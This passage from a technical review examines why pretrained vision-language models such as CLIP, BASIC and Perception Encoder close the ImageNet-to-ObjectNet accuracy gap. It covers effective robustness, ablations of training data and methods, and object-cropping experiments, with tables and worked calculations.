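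Measured by the share of the drop recovered, most of the progress came with CLIP, and BASIC added little. BASIC scores 10 points higher than CLIP on ObjectNet, but it improved by almost as much on ImageNet, so the gap between the two benchmarks hardly changed. EVA-CLIP-18B recovered more of the drop than BASIC by this measure, but only because it scores 1.9 points lower on ImageNet. The two models are equally accurate on ObjectNet.

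The two results for CLIP show the problem most clearly because they come from the same image encoder. Training a linear probe on ImageNet's labels widened the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy from 3.9 to 19.2 points. Higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for 9.2 of the 15.3 extra points, and lower ObjectNet accuracy accounts for the other 6.1. The share of the drop that CLIP had recovered fell from nine tenths to little more than half, mostly because its ImageNet accuracy rose.

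The linear probe is in one respect a fairer comparison with the 2019 networks, because they also learned from ImageNet's labels. This raised their ImageNet scores, an advantage that zero-shot models lack. The two measures roughly agree for CLIP with a linear probe, at 52% to 57% on one and 56% on the other, and disagree most for zero-shot models.

The distance measure depends on human accuracy, which is uncertain. If people scored 90% under the models' conditions, Perception Encoder would have covered 97% of the distance instead of 90%. Starting from NASNet-A's 35.8% instead of ResNet-152's 29% makes less difference, lowering CLIP's share from 66% to 62%, BASIC's from 81% to 79%, and Perception Encoder's from 90% to 89%.

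### Why ObjectNet scores can exceed ImageNet scores

A version of Perception Encoder from partway through training scored 83.3% on ImageNet and 85.8% on ObjectNet, a gap of −2.5 points. Its recovered share was therefore above 100%, meaning that it recognized household objects in odd positions more accurately than the same kinds of object in ordinary web photographs.

Pham and colleagues, who developed BASIC, fitted a curve to the scores of zero-shot models on ImageNet and five other test sets, including ObjectNet. They predicted that a model's average accuracy on the five would match its ImageNet accuracy once the latter reached about 91%. Perception Encoder has already exceeded its ImageNet accuracy with only 85.4% on ImageNet, averaging 86.8% on the same five. It still misclassifies almost a quarter of the images in one of the five, a collection of sketches, so equal accuracy is poor evidence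 that no problems remain.

The gap is negative partly because the ImageNet score covers many classes that ObjectNet lacks. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a zero-shot model has to match each breed to its name without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. CLIP chose the right breed for 93.5% of the pictures in a test with 37 breeds of cat and dog, but the right species for only 49.5% in a test with 500 species of bird. Hard distinctions of this kind probably lower zero-shot ImageNet scores, though not equally for all animals, and it is unclear by how much.

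Perception Encoder also has fewer class names to choose from on ObjectNet (113) than on ImageNet (1,000). A shorter list leaves fewer chances for error, since the model cannot mislabel a mug as "espresso" or "coffeepot" when those names are not on the list. The 2019 networks did not have this advantage if Barbu and colleagues let them choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Errors in ImageNet's labels lower the score further. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* tests SigLIP 2 on both the original validation set and a cleaner version of it.

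This 2025 comparison found that SigLIP 2's accuracy was 85.0% on the original ImageNet pictures and 92.9% on the cleaner ones. Using the second figure changes its gap from −3.0 to +4.9 points. The new gap is not fair either, because ObjectNet's labels would need the same cleaning, and the cleaner ImageNet set may also contain fewer hard pictures. But it shows that SigLIP 2's lower score on ImageNet does not mean ImageNet's pictures are harder for it to recognize.

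A linear probe raises Perception Encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 85.4% zero-shot to 89.5%. The encoder could therefore already distinguish many of the pictures it misclassified in the zero-shot test.

A proper comparison requires ImageNet scores on only the classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, and none of the ImageNet scores above is limited to those classes. CLIP's developers used matching ImageNet classes when they reported that CLIP shrank the gap by up to 75%, but that figure is an average over seven test sets and does not show the change on ObjectNet alone.

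To show how much the missing figure matters, the next table uses three assumed values for a model's accuracy on ImageNet pictures of the overlap classes: 0, 5 and 10 points above its published ImageNet score. It takes the 2019 drop as 42.5 points.

| Assumed difference (points) | CLIP's gap (points) | CLIP's recovered share (%) | Perception Encoder's gap (points) | Perception Encoder's recovered share (%) |
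|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 91 | −2.8 | 107 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 79 | 2.2 | 95 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 67 | 7.2 | 83 |

Each point of difference lowers the recovered share by 2.4 percentage points. The difference was slightly negative for the 2019 networks because the overlap classes were a little harder than average. Whether this holds for zero-shot models is unknown, but Perception Encoder's negative gap suggests that it does not. CLIP's 90% is therefore an upper estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be between about 67% and 80%.

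### Scores on all 313 classes

Zero-shot models can also be tested on all 313 ObjectNet classes. Bolya and colleagues tested several models this way because, they point out, the usual version includes only the classes that overlap with ImageNet's and so favors models that do well on those classes in particular.

| Model | Image encoder (billions of parameters) | Overlap classes (%) | All 313 classes (%) | Difference (points) |
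|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, small | 0.1 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 14.5 |
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 | 71.9 | 58.3 | 13.6 |
| SigLIP 2, medium | 0.3 | 84.4 | 73.2 | 11.2 |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 | 84.7 | 74.3 | 10.4 |
| InternVL-C | 5.5 | 80.6 | 67.2 | 13.4 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 9.9 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 9.2 |

Even the best models lose 9 or 10 points. Part of the loss comes from the longer candidate list, which makes the overlap classes harder too, and part from the other 200 classes. The scores set a lower limit on how well Perception Encoder does on those 200. If it still recognized 88.2% of the 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes with 313 names to choose from, its accuracy on the remaining 31,426 would have to be

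(0.790 × 50,000 − 0.882 × 18,574) / 31,426 = 0.736

or about 74%. A longer list can only lower the first figure, as long as the names stay the same, so the true accuracy on the other classes is at least this high. The overlap classes alone therefore make Perception Encoder look somewhat better at recognizing household objects than it is, by up to about 15 points.

Perception Encoder's lead over InternVL-C grows from 7.6 points on the overlap classes to 11.8 on all classes, which Bolya and colleagues take as a sign of their model's generality. The error rates give less support to this view, because Perception Encoder's rises by 78%, from 11.8% to 21.0%, while InternVL-C's rises by 69%, from 19.4% to 32.8%. A weaker model loses more points on a harder test even if both models' error rates rise by the same percentage.

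Accuracy on this version has also risen a lot since 2019. ResNet-152 reached 31% on all 313 classes after Barbu and colleagues retrained its last layer on 64 ObjectNet pictures per class. Perception Encoder reaches 79% without training on any ObjectNet pictures.

### Whether scores are still rising

The highest score in the table rose by 46 points between NASNet-A and BASIC, and by another 6 between BASIC and Perception Encoder. Gains in percentage points had to shrink as scores approached 100%, so the error rate is a better guide to progress. It fell from 17.7% for BASIC to 11.8% for Perception Encoder, a drop of a third in about three and a half years.

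Most of that gain had come by 2023, when LiT-22B scored 87.6%. The two models from 2025 improved on it by only 0.4 and 0.6 points, but they are much smaller. Perception Encoder's image encoder has less than a tenth as many parameters as LiT-22B's. Scores also kept rising among models of the same size. The medium SigLIP scored 80.9%, and its successor, SigLIP 2, scored 84.4% with the same encoder size and image resolution.

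The developers' own experiments do not show a ceiling either. Sun and colleagues enlarged their model from 8 to 18 billion parameters and gained one point on ObjectNet. Bolya and colleagues trained a medium-sized model for 120,000, 240,000 and 360,000 steps, and its accuracy rose almost in a straight line on most test sets. They then trained a later version with captioned videos added. Its ObjectNet accuracy kept rising up to 17 million videos, the most they tried, for a total gain of 1.1 points, while its ImageNet accuracy stopped improving after about 7 million.

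Scores were still rising in April 2025, though only slowly among the best models. Developers have released many stronger models since then, but the scores up to that date don't include them, so it is unclear whether any of them score much above 88%. Even a perfect model might not score much higher than that if some of the remaining errors come from ObjectNet's labels or from photographs that show several objects.

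## Experiments on why pretrained models do better

The pretrained models that score highest on ObjectNet learned from more and different pictures than the 2019 networks did, mostly with captions instead of labels, and with newer training methods. Most of them also never trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these differences by changing one at a time. Avoiding ImageNet's labels and improving the training method each add a few points, while captions seem to add little by themselves. The choice of training pictures probably explains most of the gain, but the evidence is indirect.

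### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually scores higher on every test set. A high ObjectNet score therefore does not show whether a model has become better at unusual photographs in particular. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They tested 204 models and used 78 ordinary ones, trained only on ImageNet and without any special method for robustness, to find the ObjectNet accuracy that usually goes with a given ImageNet accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds that figure:

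ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ImageNet, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on ObjectNet, and β is the function that maps ImageNet accuracy to expected ObjectNet accuracy.

To find β, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale the ordinary models' ImageNet and ObjectNet scores lie close to a straight line (r² = 0.95). Published scores for AlexNet, Inception-v4 and NASNet-A, three of the networks in the 2019 test, give a rough version of that line:

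logit(ObjectNet accuracy) = 1.607 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 3.032

Zero-shot CLIP has an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, and its effective robustness follows in three steps:

1. The logit of 0.762 is ln(0.762 / 0.238) = 1.164.
2. The line gives 1.607 × 1.164 − 3.032 = −1.16.
3. Converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^1.16), or about 24%.

An ordinary network with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would thus score about 24% on ObjectNet. CLIP scored 72.3%, more than 48 points higher. The same calculation for other models gives the following:

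| Model | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet accuracy on the line (%) | Actual ObjectNet accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | 81.3 | 33.8 | 36.0 | 2.2 |
| BiT-M | 85.4 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 1.8 |
| BiT-L | 87.8 | 53.5 | 58.7 | 5.2 |
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | 55.4 | 68.5 | 13.1 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 85.4 | 45.2 | 66.2 | 21.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 23.8 | 72.3 | 48.5 |
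| BASIC | 85.7 | 46.1 | 82.3 | 36.2 |
| Perception Encoder | 85.4 | 45.2 | 88.2 | 43.0 |

These values are approximate because the line is based on three networks instead of 78, and most of the models have a higher ImageNet accuracy than any of the three. The line is probably also too low, because Taori and colleagues let models choose only among the overlap classes, while the 2019 networks may have had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. But even if the shorter list raised the ordinary networks' scores by 10 points, CLIP would still be 38 points above the line.

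Effective robustness can be high in a model that is not useful. Suppose someone altered NASNet-A to answer at random half the time. Its accuracy would fall from 82.5% to about 41% on ImageNet and from 35.8% to about 18% on ObjectNet. The line gives less than 3% on ObjectNet at that ImageNet accuracy, so the altered network would have an effective robustness of about 15 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted test set. For the altered network, it would be about −18 points. They argue that a worthwhile improvement should raise both measures.

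Of the 204 models, 86 used a method meant to make them more robust, such as training on distorted pictures. These methods often helped with artificial distortions but did almost nothing for natural changes such as those in ObjectNet. Excluding the ordinary models, the correlation between average accuracy on distorted pictures and effective robustness on ObjectNet was only 0.06. Only training on much more data helped on several test sets, but the gains were small and some models had none. In 2020, Taori and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would probably take new algorithms.

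### CLIP's 75% figure

A year later, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported a reduction of up to 75%, averaged over ObjectNet and six other test sets: a repeat of the ImageNet test set with new pictures (ImageNetV2), sketches, artistic renditions, two sets of video frames, and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified (ImageNet-A). The 75% figure is for the best of several CLIP models.

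An average of this kind can change a lot without any change on ObjectNet. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so networks no better than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Taori and colleagues found that for better networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises by at least 8 points for each further point on ImageNet. Such a test set adds a very large gap to the old average, and newer models close much of that gap simply because they make different mistakes from a ResNet-50.

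### Training on ImageNet's labels

Zero-shot models might do better because they never learned ImageNet's particular habits. Radford and colleagues tested this with the linear probe on ImageNet's labels. They equate its gain on ImageNet with about three years of progress in the field, but it lost accuracy on four of the other test sets:

| Test set | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
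| ImageNet renditions | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet sketches | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |

Accuracy on the two video sets hardly changed. ImageNetV2, which closely follows ImageNet's collection procedure, was the only shifted test set on which accuracy clearly rose. The probe therefore seems to have learned something about how ImageNet's makers chose their pictures that didn't help on the other sets and did some harm.

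Radford and colleagues write that the linear probe removed almost all of CLIP's effective robustness. By the rough line above, effective robustness on ObjectNet fell from about 46 points to 21 when both tests used ImageNet's class names. Only 3.8 of those 25 points came from lower accuracy on ObjectNet. The rest came from higher ImageNet accuracy, which raises the ObjectNet score expected of the model. With the probe, CLIP still recognized 66% of ObjectNet's photographs, 30 points more than NASNet-A, although the two differ by only 3 points on ImageNet. Avoiding ImageNet's labels can therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead over the 2019 networks.

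Radford and colleagues also compared models at equal ImageNet accuracy. They trained probes on between 1 and 128 labelled pictures per class. With 16 per class, the probe matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate on average on the shifted test sets. This gap cannot be due to a higher expected score for the probe, since the ImageNet accuracy was the same. The probe could have learned patterns specific to ImageNet, or it could simply be hard to learn a class from 16 examples, whereas the zero-shot model is given the class name.

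Both experiments changed only the last step of classification. Developers often fine-tune the whole network on ImageNet, which may reduce robustness more. Radford and colleagues noted that CLIP's large and varied training set or its use of captions could also have made it robust, whether or not it was trained on ImageNet.

### Captions or pictures

Separating the effect of captions from that of the pictures requires training two models on the same pictures, one with captions and one with labels. ImageNet comes with labels only, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered text for some of its pictures. An older release of ImageNet listed the web address of every picture, and many came from Flickr, which still had their titles, descriptions and tags. After removing pictures outside the standard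 training set and text with profanity, the team had 463,622 pictures with both a label and the photographer's text, a collection they called ImageNet-Captions.

They then trained a small CLIP model on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the pictures and labels. On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model followed the same line, so training on captions made a model no more robust than training on labels. Neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

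The caption models were weak. The best one reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, while the classifier trained on labels reached 48.7% on ImageNet. AlexNet scored 6.8% on ObjectNet in 2019 despite its much higher ImageNet accuracy, but the two tests probably used different candidate lists, so the rough line above does not apply to the models in this experiment. The experiment would not have shown a benefit of captions that appears only in much larger models or with hundreds of millions of pairs.

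Fang and colleagues addressed this objection in part. They repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions, and trained only the image encoder from scratch. Accuracy rose, but effective robustness did not. They also replaced each caption with a sentence that gave only the class name. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5%, slightly above the classifier's, but again did not improve effective robustness. So CLIP's method of comparing pictures with text works about as well as ordinary training when the text carries the same information as the labels. The photographers' extra words mainly lowered accuracy.

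Another limit of ImageNet-Captions is that its captions are close to being labels with extra words. ImageNet's makers found their pictures by searching for class names, which is why 94% of the pictures have the class name somewhere in their text. Ordinary web captions may teach a model things that a single label does not, such as which other objects are in the room, but that effect would be hard to detect using pictures chosen to show one class each.

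Fang and colleagues' second experiment used a more varied collection, 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. They compared a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions with a model that used very little text. The second model started as an image encoder trained without captions to match two altered copies of the same picture. The researchers then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures whose captions matched exactly one class, and trained the encoder to predict those classes.

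| Training on the Flickr pictures | ImageNet (%) | Average on shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures alone, then class names found in captions | 35.7 | 18.8 |

In both cases the average on the shifted sets is about 53% of the ImageNet score. Both models were more robust than models trained on ImageNet, although one of them had hardly used language. Much of ImageNet also comes from Flickr, so the website is unlikely to explain the difference. The two collections differ more in how their images were selected. The Flickr collection included whatever people had posted with an English title or description, whether or not it clearly showed a particular object.

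Fang and colleagues also ruled out the wording of class names and contrastive training alone as explanations. They tried more than a hundred wordings with a trained CLIP model, including sentences made of random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does. They then tested several models trained on ImageNet pictures by matching altered copies, a contrastive method related to CLIP's. These models had little or no effective robustness.

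The team concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images, and that captions matter indirectly, because they let developers use a wide range of images without paying anyone to label them. The experiments support this when results are averaged over several test sets. They are weaker evidence for ObjectNet, because all the models tested were far less accurate than those that have recovered most of the 2019 drop.

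### The amount of data

Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size as a cause, citing earlier experiments. In one, Taori and colleagues trained networks on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell with less data, but the networks stayed on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. The experiment did not use ObjectNet, and no training set was larger than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues warned that more data might raise networks above that line only beyond ImageNet's size.

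The BiT models give some evidence about larger datasets. BiT-L beats BiT-S by 22.7 points on ObjectNet, but it is also more accurate on ImageNet, and the rough line accounts for 19.7 of those points on that basis. So the extra data helped a great deal on ObjectNet, but mostly in the way that any improvement in ImageNet accuracy would have.

Another comparison suggests that adding more web data to an already large set has a modest effect. For Perception Encoder, Bolya and colleagues first used the original CLIP method to train a model on 2.3 billion image-text pairs, nearly six times as many as OpenAI had used. The model had the same basic design as OpenAI's best CLIP model. Counting repeats, it was trained on a similar number of examples, 12 billion compared with 12.8 billion for OpenAI's model, so each image was repeated less often. It scored 73.7% on ObjectNet, 1.4 points more than OpenAI's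 model, and 78.9% on ImageNet, 2.7 points more. The comparison is not exact, since OpenAI's model used larger images, which usually helps, and the two teams selected their data differently.

### Training method

Bolya and colleagues then improved the training method step by step, using the same 2.3 billion pairs, the same model size and roughly the same amount of computation. The next table shows how much each step added. Its last column uses the rough line to estimate how much ObjectNet accuracy would change in an ordinary network with the same ImageNet gain.

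| Change, in the order they made it | ImageNet (points) | ObjectNet (points) | ObjectNet change on the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with small images, then enlarge them | 0.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Double the batch size | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| New optimizer and higher learning rate | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Finish with larger images (336 pixels) | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| New encoding of positions in the image | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
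| Learned weighting of parts of the image | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Stronger augmentation | +0.1 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| Training with parts of the image hidden | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Total | +2.4 | +7.2 | +5.2 |

The new method raised ObjectNet accuracy from 73.7% to 80.9% and ImageNet accuracy from 78.9% to 81.3%, so the gap between them fell from 5.2 points to 0.4. The training images stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with the view that robustness depends almost entirely on them. But the last column shows that most of the ObjectNet gain is what one would expect from a general improvement in accuracy.

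Augmentation is the clearest exception, adding 2.4 points on ObjectNet and almost nothing on ImageNet. During training, the program cropped the pictures heavily at random, changed their brightness and colour saturation, and flipped some of them left to right. Bolya and colleagues think that cropping out part of the scene makes the model use the whole caption, and that changing the brightness helps with dim photographs. None of these operations shows an object from below or turns it upside down, so the gain may come more from handling the lighting and framing of home snapshots than from handling the rotations and viewpoints that ObjectNet's makers assigned.

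Earlier evidence on lighting was mixed. Among the artificial distortions that Taori and colleagues tried, changes in brightness correlated most strongly with effective robustness on ObjectNet, at 0.48, followed by saturation at 0.43. But these correlations fell to 0.11 and 0.08 when the team applied the changes without first saving the pictures as compressed files. Models trained on brighter pictures were also not much more robust.

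The steps in the table are cumulative, so a different order might have given different gains. Doubling the batch size also doubled the number of examples processed during training, from 12 to 24 billion, so the model trained on each pair about ten times instead of five. The total of 7.2 points therefore includes some effect of longer training. Changes of 0.1 or 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

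Bolya and colleagues also compared the old and new methods at three model sizes. On most test sets, accuracy rose with size at about the same rate under both methods, but on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A it rose clearly faster with the new method. The benefit on ObjectNet is therefore unlikely to disappear in larger models.

In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) found that, for most image encoders, enlarging the text encoder raised zero-shot accuracy up to a point and then lowered it. They trained every combination of five image encoders and six text encoders on two collections of captioned web pictures. Linear probes on the same image encoders did not get worse, so the decline came from matching images to text and not from the image features. Stronger regularization of the text encoder, which discourages it from fitting the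 training captions too closely, removed the decline.

Char and colleagues' result shows that two models with equally good image features can have different zero-shot scores. ObjectNet is one of the 30 tasks in the study's overall average, but they did not include it in any of the four smaller groups they analysed separately. A single test set can behave differently from the average, so the result does not show how text encoder size affects ObjectNet accuracy.

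### Whether web data already contains ObjectNet's conditions

If the training pictures are the main reason pretrained models do better, the models may have learned to cope with unfamiliar views, or they may have seen so many pictures that few views are unfamiliar. Radford and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. They tested CLIP on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it recognized only 88% of them, fewer than a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. When they searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no pictures that looked like MNIST's. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix neural networks' underlying weakness with unfamiliar pictures and instead relies on training data so broad that almost any test picture resembles something in it.

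CLIP's training data probably included some pictures of household objects lying on a floor or seen from above, though how many is unknown. OpenAI collected the data by searching for pictures whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. The list included every entry in WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, so it covered all the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. CLIP may therefore have seen many times more pictures of mugs or drills than the roughly 1,200 per class in ImageNet, and no worker had to confirm that those pictures showed the object clearly.

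Besides similar pictures, a training set can contain copies of the test pictures themselves. CLIP's training set predates ObjectNet, but Radford and colleagues checked other test sets, comparing accuracy on pictures with and without copies in the training data. On average, they found copies of 3.2% of a test set's pictures, and the copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% copied. A copy often helps little because the text paired with it does not include the information being tested.

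If 12.1% of ObjectNet's photographs had leaked, and a later model with 88% accuracy on the rest classified every leaked one correctly, its overall score would rise by 0.121 × 12, or about 1.5 points. With 3.2% leaked, the gain would be at most 0.4 points. Leakage on this scale could change the order of the leading models but could not explain a rise of 40 or 50 points since 2019.

Removing copies of ObjectNet pictures from the training set still leaves similar ones, such as other pictures of a mug on its side. To measure the effect of these similar pictures, researchers would have to remove every training picture that resembles ObjectNet's more closely than ImageNet's do, train the model again, and compare it with a model that lost the same number of pictures at random. If the first model's accuracy on ObjectNet fell much further, similarity would be the main cause of the pretrained model's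 better accuracy, but if it hardly fell, the model must have learned something more general. None of the experiments by Radford, Fang or Bolya and their colleagues includes this test.

### The choice of baseline

The same uncertainty affects effective robustness as a measure. The networks that define the line were trained on ImageNet, so their ImageNet accuracy measures how well they do on familiar kinds of pictures, but ImageNet is an unfamiliar test for zero-shot CLIP. The measure therefore compares the accuracy those networks lose on unfamiliar data with the difference between CLIP's accuracies on two unfamiliar tests.

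Suppose a network trained only on phone pictures taken in people's homes scores 40% on ImageNet and 60% on ObjectNet. The line gives about 2% on ObjectNet for a network with 40% on ImageNet, so this network would have an effective robustness of about 58 points, more than CLIP's. But it would do well on ObjectNet only because it was trained on similar pictures, and it would do badly on ImageNet for the same reason the 2019 networks did badly on ObjectNet.

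If the Flickr-trained models of Fang and colleagues were the baseline, much of the robustness these models show relative to ImageNet models would disappear by definition. A fairer baseline would use each model's accuracy on new pictures from its own training source, but web pictures lack reliable labels for such a test. Effective robustness is still useful for comparing models trained on the same pictures, as in the ImageNet-Captions experiment. When models are trained on different pictures, a large value may mean only that one training collection is closer to ObjectNet than the other.

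### How much the experiments explain

With ImageNet's class names, zero-shot CLIP was about 34 points more accurate on ObjectNet than NASNet-A. Judging by the linear probe, 3.8 of these points come from CLIP not being trained on ImageNet's labels. Based on the rough line, about 8 more come from the probe's higher ImageNet accuracy. That leaves about 22 points, some of which may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

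No experiment has isolated the cause of those 22 points. Captions are an unlikely explanation, at least in small models, and better augmentation cannot be one, because CLIP's developers used only random crops. The kind of pictures in the training set remains the strongest candidate, but the collections researchers have compared differ in subject, selection and picture quality all at once, so it is unclear whether CLIP did better because its training pictures showed objects in more positions and rooms or because more of them looked like ordinary snapshots.

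## Tests with cropped objects and images of several objects

Objects in snapshots taken at home differ in position from those in typical ImageNet pictures, and they often fill less of the frame and have other things around them. Researchers have measured how much the framing and surroundings matter by cropping the photographs to the labelled object. For networks trained only on ImageNet, cropping raises ObjectNet accuracy by 5 to 30 points, and differences in how testers prepare the full photographs probably explain much of that range. Even a 15-point gain leaves most of the 2019 drop. Models like CLIP seem to benefit less from cropping and may even lose accuracy.

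### Borji's crops

Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that the 2019 test mixed up object recognition, which means naming a single object, with object detection, which means finding and naming the objects in a scene. ImageNet pictures often show one object close up, so a network trained on them might fail on a photo of a crowded kitchen even if it had no trouble with unusual rotations or viewpoints.

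To test this, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes. When objects of the same class stood close together, such as chairs around a table, he tried to include them all in one box. He then ran six ImageNet-trained networks on both the boxes and the full photographs: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet.

All six models did better on the cropped objects than on the full photographs. The gain was clearest for bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Safety pins were among the easiest objects in both conditions. Their photographs usually show a single pin, often in someone's hand, so cropping removed little.

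Borji found that cropping raised overall accuracy by 20 to 30 points over the full photographs tested with his own code, but by only 10 to 15 points over the accuracies published in 2019. The gains differ because his networks scored lower on full photographs than the networks in the 2019 test did.

The larger figure compares two results from the same code, but its baseline scores are unusually low. The smaller figure compares results from two different test programs. Borji expected accuracy with the original code to rise by more than 10 points if it used his boxes. But if that code already used several altered copies of each picture, as he suspected, its scores may already include some of the benefit of cropping.

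He estimated that at least 15 points of the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet would remain. He assumed that crops would add 30 points to the 2019 scores and subtracted those from a drop of 45. The gain he measured over the published scores was only 10 to 15 points, which leaves a gap of 25 to 35.

### Centred objects in cluttered rooms

In 2020 Borji wrote that ObjectNet's pictures appeared more cluttered than ImageNet's, but that he had not counted the objects in them. His description seems to conflict with the one given by ObjectNet's makers, who meant the object to be near the centre of the picture and rarely hidden.

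Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found evidence for both descriptions. They resized each picture to 36 sizes, cropped a square at each of nine positions, and counted a position as correct if the network recognized the object there at any size. On ObjectNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy was about 23 points lower at the worst position than at the centre. The difference was about 1 to 5 points on ImageNet and two sets of drawings and other renditions. They also ran an object detector with a long list of object names and found more distracting objects in ObjectNet than in ImageNet.

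An object in the middle of the picture can still have many others around it, like a mug on a crowded counter. The claim that objects are rarely hidden is harder to reconcile with the photographs, since Borji reports that hands partly cover the object in many of them.

### What a crop changes

Cropping removes other objects and most of the background. It also makes the object larger in pixels, because the tester enlarges the crop to the network's fixed input size, and it singles out the object to be labeled. A gain from cropping could come from any of these changes.

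*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of object size from the other effects of cropping. Ten volunteers cropped the objects by hand from ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified. The team then tested a ResNet-50 on the crops at close to the objects' original size. Accuracy rose from 0% to 16.9%, which the team attributes mainly to the missing background. Enlarging the crops to the network's usual input size raised accuracy to 25.2%.

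Doubling the size of the crop helped small objects most. Accuracy rose from 7.6% to 27.5% for objects whose longer side was between a sixteenth and an eighth of the picture's, but only from 11.9% to 13.8% for objects that spanned more than half of the picture in one direction.

The share attributed to background is probably too high, because almost any change to pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong would correct some errors. ObjectNet's images were not selected this way, and nobody seems to have repeated the size experiment on Borji's boxes.

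Li and colleagues also tried boxes from a detection program, which had to find the object without help:

| Network | Full picture (%) | Boxes found by a program (%) | Boxes drawn by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 22.3 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

Hand-drawn boxes gave the best results for all three networks. The volunteers knew the label when they drew the boxes, so part of the boxes' advantage comes from information that a classifier does not normally have. The rest may come from mistakes by the detection program.

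Another possible explanation for the gain is that networks trained on close-ups do better on close-ups. Borji's 2021 paper tests this on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlines of the objects. He fine-tuned three copies of a small network on 700 pictures from ten classes, one on full pictures, one on boxes and one on objects cut out along their outlines, and tested each copy on the same kind of picture. The copies scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%. The 11-point gap between full pictures and boxes suggests that boxes make the task easier even when the training and test pictures are of the same kind. The further 2.3 points for outlines could be chance, since there were only 300 test pictures.

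### BiT on the same boxes

In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) tested three versions of their model on images cropped to Borji's bounding boxes. The versions differ mainly in their pretraining data, so the results show whether cropping helps less after pretraining on more data.

| Version | Pretraining pictures (millions) | Full photograph, top-1 (%) | Object crop, top-1 (%) | Gain (points) | ImageNet top-1 minus crop score (points) |
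|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | 1.3 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 5.6 | 39.7 |
| BiT-M | 14 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 5.8 | 32.6 |
| BiT-L | 300 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 5.1 | 23.7 |

The last column uses ImageNet accuracies of 81.3%, 85.4% and 87.5%. The gain from cropping is only about a quarter of the 20 to 30 points that Borji found with his own code, although the boxes are the same. Part of the reason is probably the treatment of the full photographs. Kolesnikov and colleagues shrank each one until its shorter side was 512 pixels and cut a square of 480 pixels from the centre. Taesiri and colleagues give the shape of ObjectNet's phone pictures as 2:3 or 9:16. For a 9:16 picture, the share that remains is

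480² / (512 × 910) = 0.49

and for a 2:3 picture it is 59%. The "full photograph" in the BiT test was therefore already a crop that removed 40% to 50% of the scene, and the object was usually near the centre of what was left.

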